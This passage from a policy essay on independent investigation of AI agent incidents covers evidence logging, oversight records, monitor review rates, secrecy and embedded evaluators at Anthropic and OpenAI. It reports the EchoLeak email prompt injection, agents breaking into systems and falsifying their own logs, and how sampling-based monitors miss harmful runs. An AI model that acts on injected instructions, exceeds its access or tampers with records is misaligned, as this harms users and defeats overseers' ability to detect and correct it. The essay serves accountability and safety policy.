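The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal private data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding had failed to filter the email (a system factor), the email was in an inbox the assistant could read (a contextual factor), and the assistant may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from its user (a cognitive error). Public notices support this outline, but they don't show whether the assistant failed to recognise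 the instructions as hostile or recognised them and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning, and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times and identifiers. Developers should also record the model's exact version and settings, the state of the tools it used, and what changed in training or scaffolding with each new version. Investigators who don't know the version may test a model that has since been corrected, and they need the record of changes to tell whether a recent update introduced the fault.

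How long to keep all this is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the developer extends if an investigation becomes necessary. They reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. But 30 days can be too short. OpenAI learned only in August 2026 that its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June, and a developer that deleted logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the break-in by then. Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' conversations quickly but a much weaker reason to delete logs of internal tests, so a law could reasonably require developers to keep those logs for a year or more.

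Developers also have to protect the logs from the agents, because the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. This would mean storing logs where the agents lack permission to change them.

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its report reaches similar conclusions about evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, the report warns that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. Participants wanted developers to also record activity in the model's reasoning. They pointed out that the records may be spread among the model's provider, a cloud company and a reseller,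 so customers need contracts that give them audit rights and require suppliers to preserve evidence. In an abstract that NIST published for the workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that forensic work on agents fails unless someone captured, before the incident, the conditions needed to reproduce it.

NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and to consider changes to its guidance on logging. That would show developers what good records look like, but NIST can't make private companies keep them. After its first case with missing logs, an investigation board could recommend a legal duty to keep records, as the NTSB did for crash data from cars. It would be better for Congress to impose that duty in the law that creates the board.

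### From the alert to the decision

A week after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious agent incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

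METR's proposal calls for researchers to have enough access to run the models in situations similar to the incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to provide the basic facts sooner. It had already documented 44 incidents across the industry, so a developer would have to choose which ones to investigate in this depth.

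Both proposals are mainly about technical causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow from an aviation scheme with levels for poor supervision and organisational influences, but their own list of causes doesn't include an engineer misjudging an alert or a manager restarting a test. METR wants to know which safeguards were active and would interview staff, but it mainly asks about the "motives" behind the model's behaviour. An investigator looking into oversight would need the same logs and also records about people.

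| Stage | Records | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Output of the monitoring system, its settings, alerts that staff closed | Whether the system detected the behaviour, and when |
| Recipients | Paging records, internal messages, handover notes | Who saw the alert and what else they knew |
| Decision to pause or resume | Written rules, approvals, private interviews | Who had the authority to stop the work, and why they let it continue |
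| Staffing and incentives | Rotas, number of alerts per shift, budgets, deadlines, criteria for bonuses | Whether staff had the time to investigate and a reason to act |
| Board and regulators | Directors' papers, incident reports, regulators' files | How far the warning travelled, and what anyone did about it |

The order matters because each answer determines where the investigator looks next. If the monitoring system raised no alert, the investigator examines its design and coverage. If an alert reached an engineer who had no power to stop the run, the fault lies in the company's rules. If the engineer had the power but expected trouble for using it, the investigator should look at deadlines and at how managers treated people who had paused work before.

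Internal messages are probably the most valuable of these records. They show what people believed before they knew the outcome, so they are the best protection against hindsight. Private interviews can explain what the messages leave out, such as whether an engineer wrote "not blocking" because she had checked the alert carefully or because she had dismissed 40 similar ones that week.

If a developer has had many incidents, an investigator could also compare them. For example, the investigator could find out in which of OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control someone paused the work, then compare the workload, rules and deadlines in those cases with those in the cases where the work continued.

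To find out what the directors knew, an investigator would compare the papers they received with the alerts from the same period. If an alert is missing from the papers, the company might have had no rule for escalating it, or someone might have left it out. An investigator could make the same comparison for regulators, using the incident reports the developer filed. If a regulator received an accurate warning and did nothing, only an investigator with access to the regulator's files could explain why. Senator Markey's bill would explicitly support a request for those files.

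### How the amount of review affects the chance of a warning

A simple example shows how a technical weakness and a management decision can combine. Suppose that a developer's agents do something harmful in 50 runs. The company reviews 5% of all runs, chosen at random, and a review catches half of the harmful runs it covers. Each harmful run then has a 2.5% chance of discovery (0.05 × 0.5). If the misses are independent, the chance that the company catches none of the 50 is

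(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^50 ≈ 28%.

| Share of runs reviewed | Share of reviewed harmful runs caught | Chance of catching none of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 28% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 8% |
| 9% | 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | Less than one in a quadrillion |

How often a review catches a harmful run is a technical question, which engineers can answer by testing the detector on runs they already know to be harmful. The share of runs reviewed, here 5%, is a management decision about how much computing power and staff time to use. At that rate, even a perfect detector would leave an 8% chance of missing every harmful run. Raising the share from 5% to 9% would help as much as raising the detector's catch rate from 50% to 90%. An inquiry limited to the technical cause would probably recommend a better detector without examining who decided to review 5% of runs.

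Managers may have had a defensible reason for reviewing only 5% of runs. Suppose the 50 harmful runs are among 100,000, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Reviewing every run would produce about 1,025 alerts, only 25 of them real. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than four working weeks to check them, dismissing about 40 false alarms for every real one. So a company that increases review without adding staff or reducing false alarms may only move the failure from the detector to the people reading its alerts. An investigator would need the false-alarm rate and the staffing figures as well as the 5%.

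The reassuring last row of the table also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that the detector has a 50% chance of recognising this kind of behaviour, in which case it catches every harmful run it reviews, and that otherwise it catches none. On average, it still catches half of the harmful runs it reviews. But if the company reviews 5% of runs, the chance of catching none of the 50 rises from 28% to 54%, and reviewing every run only lowers it to 50%.

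Misses can also share an organisational cause, such as OpenAI's weaker monitoring of research workloads. If all 50 harmful runs fall in a category that nobody reviews, the company will catch none of them, whatever the detector's accuracy or the average share of runs reviewed. So an investigator should ask for the review rate in each category of work and check the missed runs for common features. Outside testing can also reveal shared weaknesses before an incident. METR reported in October that a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring had found several.

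### Secrets

Developers' most common objection to outside investigators is that they would see trade secrets. This is a bigger problem for finding the technical cause than for examining oversight. An investigator has to study training data and methods that competitors would like to have in order to learn whether training rewarded agents for cheating. Checking whether the engineer on call could stop a run takes only a rota, a policy and some messages, and a company could remove commercially sensitive details from these records without hiding who knew what.

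When investigators need technical secrets, they can examine them on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. This also limits what a thief could take from the investigators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A national board would hold evidence from several developers, making it an even more attractive target. It could reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive files with the developers and keeping only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

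Legal privilege may be harder to deal with, and it could keep investigators from seeing CrowdStrike's analysis for OpenAI's lawyers. But privilege generally covers communications with lawyers and material they prepare for litigation, not the underlying facts. An alert that the monitoring system sent in June remains an ordinary business record even if a lawyer asks for a copy in August. Investigators can demand the original records and interview the engineers. Congress could also let companies share privileged analysis with the board without losing the privilege in other proceedings. This would encourage cooperation and preserve a protection that companies have good reason to want.

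National security will restrict some investigations, for example if an agent fails while working on a military network or exposes a weakness in one. The NTSB already faces this problem when it investigates collisions between civil and military aircraft. An AI board would need some staff with security clearances, secure places to work, and a classified annex for details it can't publish. The law should also let the board challenge a claim of secrecy before someone other than the agency or company that made it. Otherwise, an agency embarrassed by its supervision of a contractor could claim secrecy to keep that supervision out of the report.

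Publishing details of what a monitor misses could also help attackers, and other developers may have the same weakness. The board could send those developers the details first, give them a deadline to fix the weakness, and then publish a fuller account. It should not delay findings about decisions, since other companies could immediately use them to check their own rules.

### Interpreting the evidence

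A model may behave differently each time investigators run it, which ExecutiveGov lists among the difficulties identified at NIST's workshop. It helps to have the same version, settings and tools as in the incident. Investigators can then run the situation many times and report how often the behaviour appears. If it occurs in 1% of runs, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Not seeing it would not prove that the original logs were wrong, because the reconstruction may lack some condition of the incident.

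Reproducing the behaviour also isn't enough to explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model can do something harmful for benign reasons, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found such explanations. *Model Incrimination* proposes a procedure and tries it in six test environments. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. For example, if an agent seems to have broken into a server because it misunderstood its permissions, they can state the permissions more clearly and see whether it still breaks in. The written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the model, so the procedure relies on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

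Findings about oversight depend much less on such experiments. A board can establish from records whether an alert reached a manager at 2 a.m. and whether the manager let the run continue. It could publish these findings while the cause of the model's behaviour was still uncertain, as the cyber board did when it criticised Microsoft's management of its keys without knowing how the hackers had obtained one. It would have to be more careful about claiming that a pause would have prevented the harm, since that depends on what the agents would have done next.

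Investigators will usually have too much evidence to read without AI, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident did. They can measure how reliable the model is by planting known examples. Suppose they hide 100 harmful passages in the logs and the model finds 80 of them. If it also finds 40 real passages that people then confirm, the true number is probably about 50. That estimate holds only if the planted passages are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful if the agents were trying to hide what they did. Investigators should also read a random sample themselves and use models from more than one developer, including at least one developer with no stake in the case.

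People who can do this work are scarce, and many have ties to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit.

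Money is less of a problem for METR than it would be for a public board. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly five times what the Chemical Safety Board receives in a year. A board with the Chemical Safety Board's budget could still employ a small permanent staff and hire independent specialists for each case, as Finland does. Specialists in alerts, staffing and organisational decisions are easier to find outside the AI industry, since hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have faced similar problems for decades.

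### Standing access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have begun letting outsiders work inside the company before anything goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. In the passage Gyges quotes, the team's tasks include reporting incidents and checking that the company follows its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

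Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. The six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

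OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, each of which has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding results.
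- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's tests for traits such as deception, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls a six-week pilot.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

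| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Voluntary; Anthropic chose the evaluator | Voluntary; OpenAI chose the assessors and must approve the staff Apollo may talk to |
| Scope | Close to that of internal risk assessors, but without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | A separate agreed subject for each organisation |
| Redaction | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrow redactions that METR may publicly question | OpenAI may remove confidential information; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
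| Continuity | Promised as ongoing | Pilots of six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; a second stage planned for Transluce in early 2027 |

Both arrangements improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Under the new terms, OpenAI may not demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may still withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it isn't technically feasible.

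For questions about oversight, however, OpenAI's terms are much more restrictive than Anthropic's. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled her request to stop a run. The best independent evidence would probably be in the company's Slack messages, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor has access to Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions. The rule restricts findings about models less, because Apollo can test models itself.

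Employees who have seen colleagues dismissed, whatever the reason, may also hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor. OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, and all three have criticised the new terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. A statutory board could offer witnesses legal protection, which neither company's arrangement can fully replace.

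OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors may ask to talk to other employees and can request confirmation of what they hear informally. thezvi considers the four projects valuable but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a survey of misbehaviour that included an analysis of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

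METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to what an oversight inquiry needs, because METR is allowed to publish findings on incidents and company practices. But the arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, and METR could say publicly what had happened, but it couldn't make the company hand over any more documents.

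Standing assessors could still make a later investigation faster and more reliable. They would already know the monitoring system when an incident occurred, and might notice if logs were incomplete. The outsiders who reviewed the Hugging Face attack lacked this prior knowledge. A board could require assessors to preserve their notes and could interview them as witnesses, but it should not let them write its conclusions because, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they might have to criticise their own earlier assessments.
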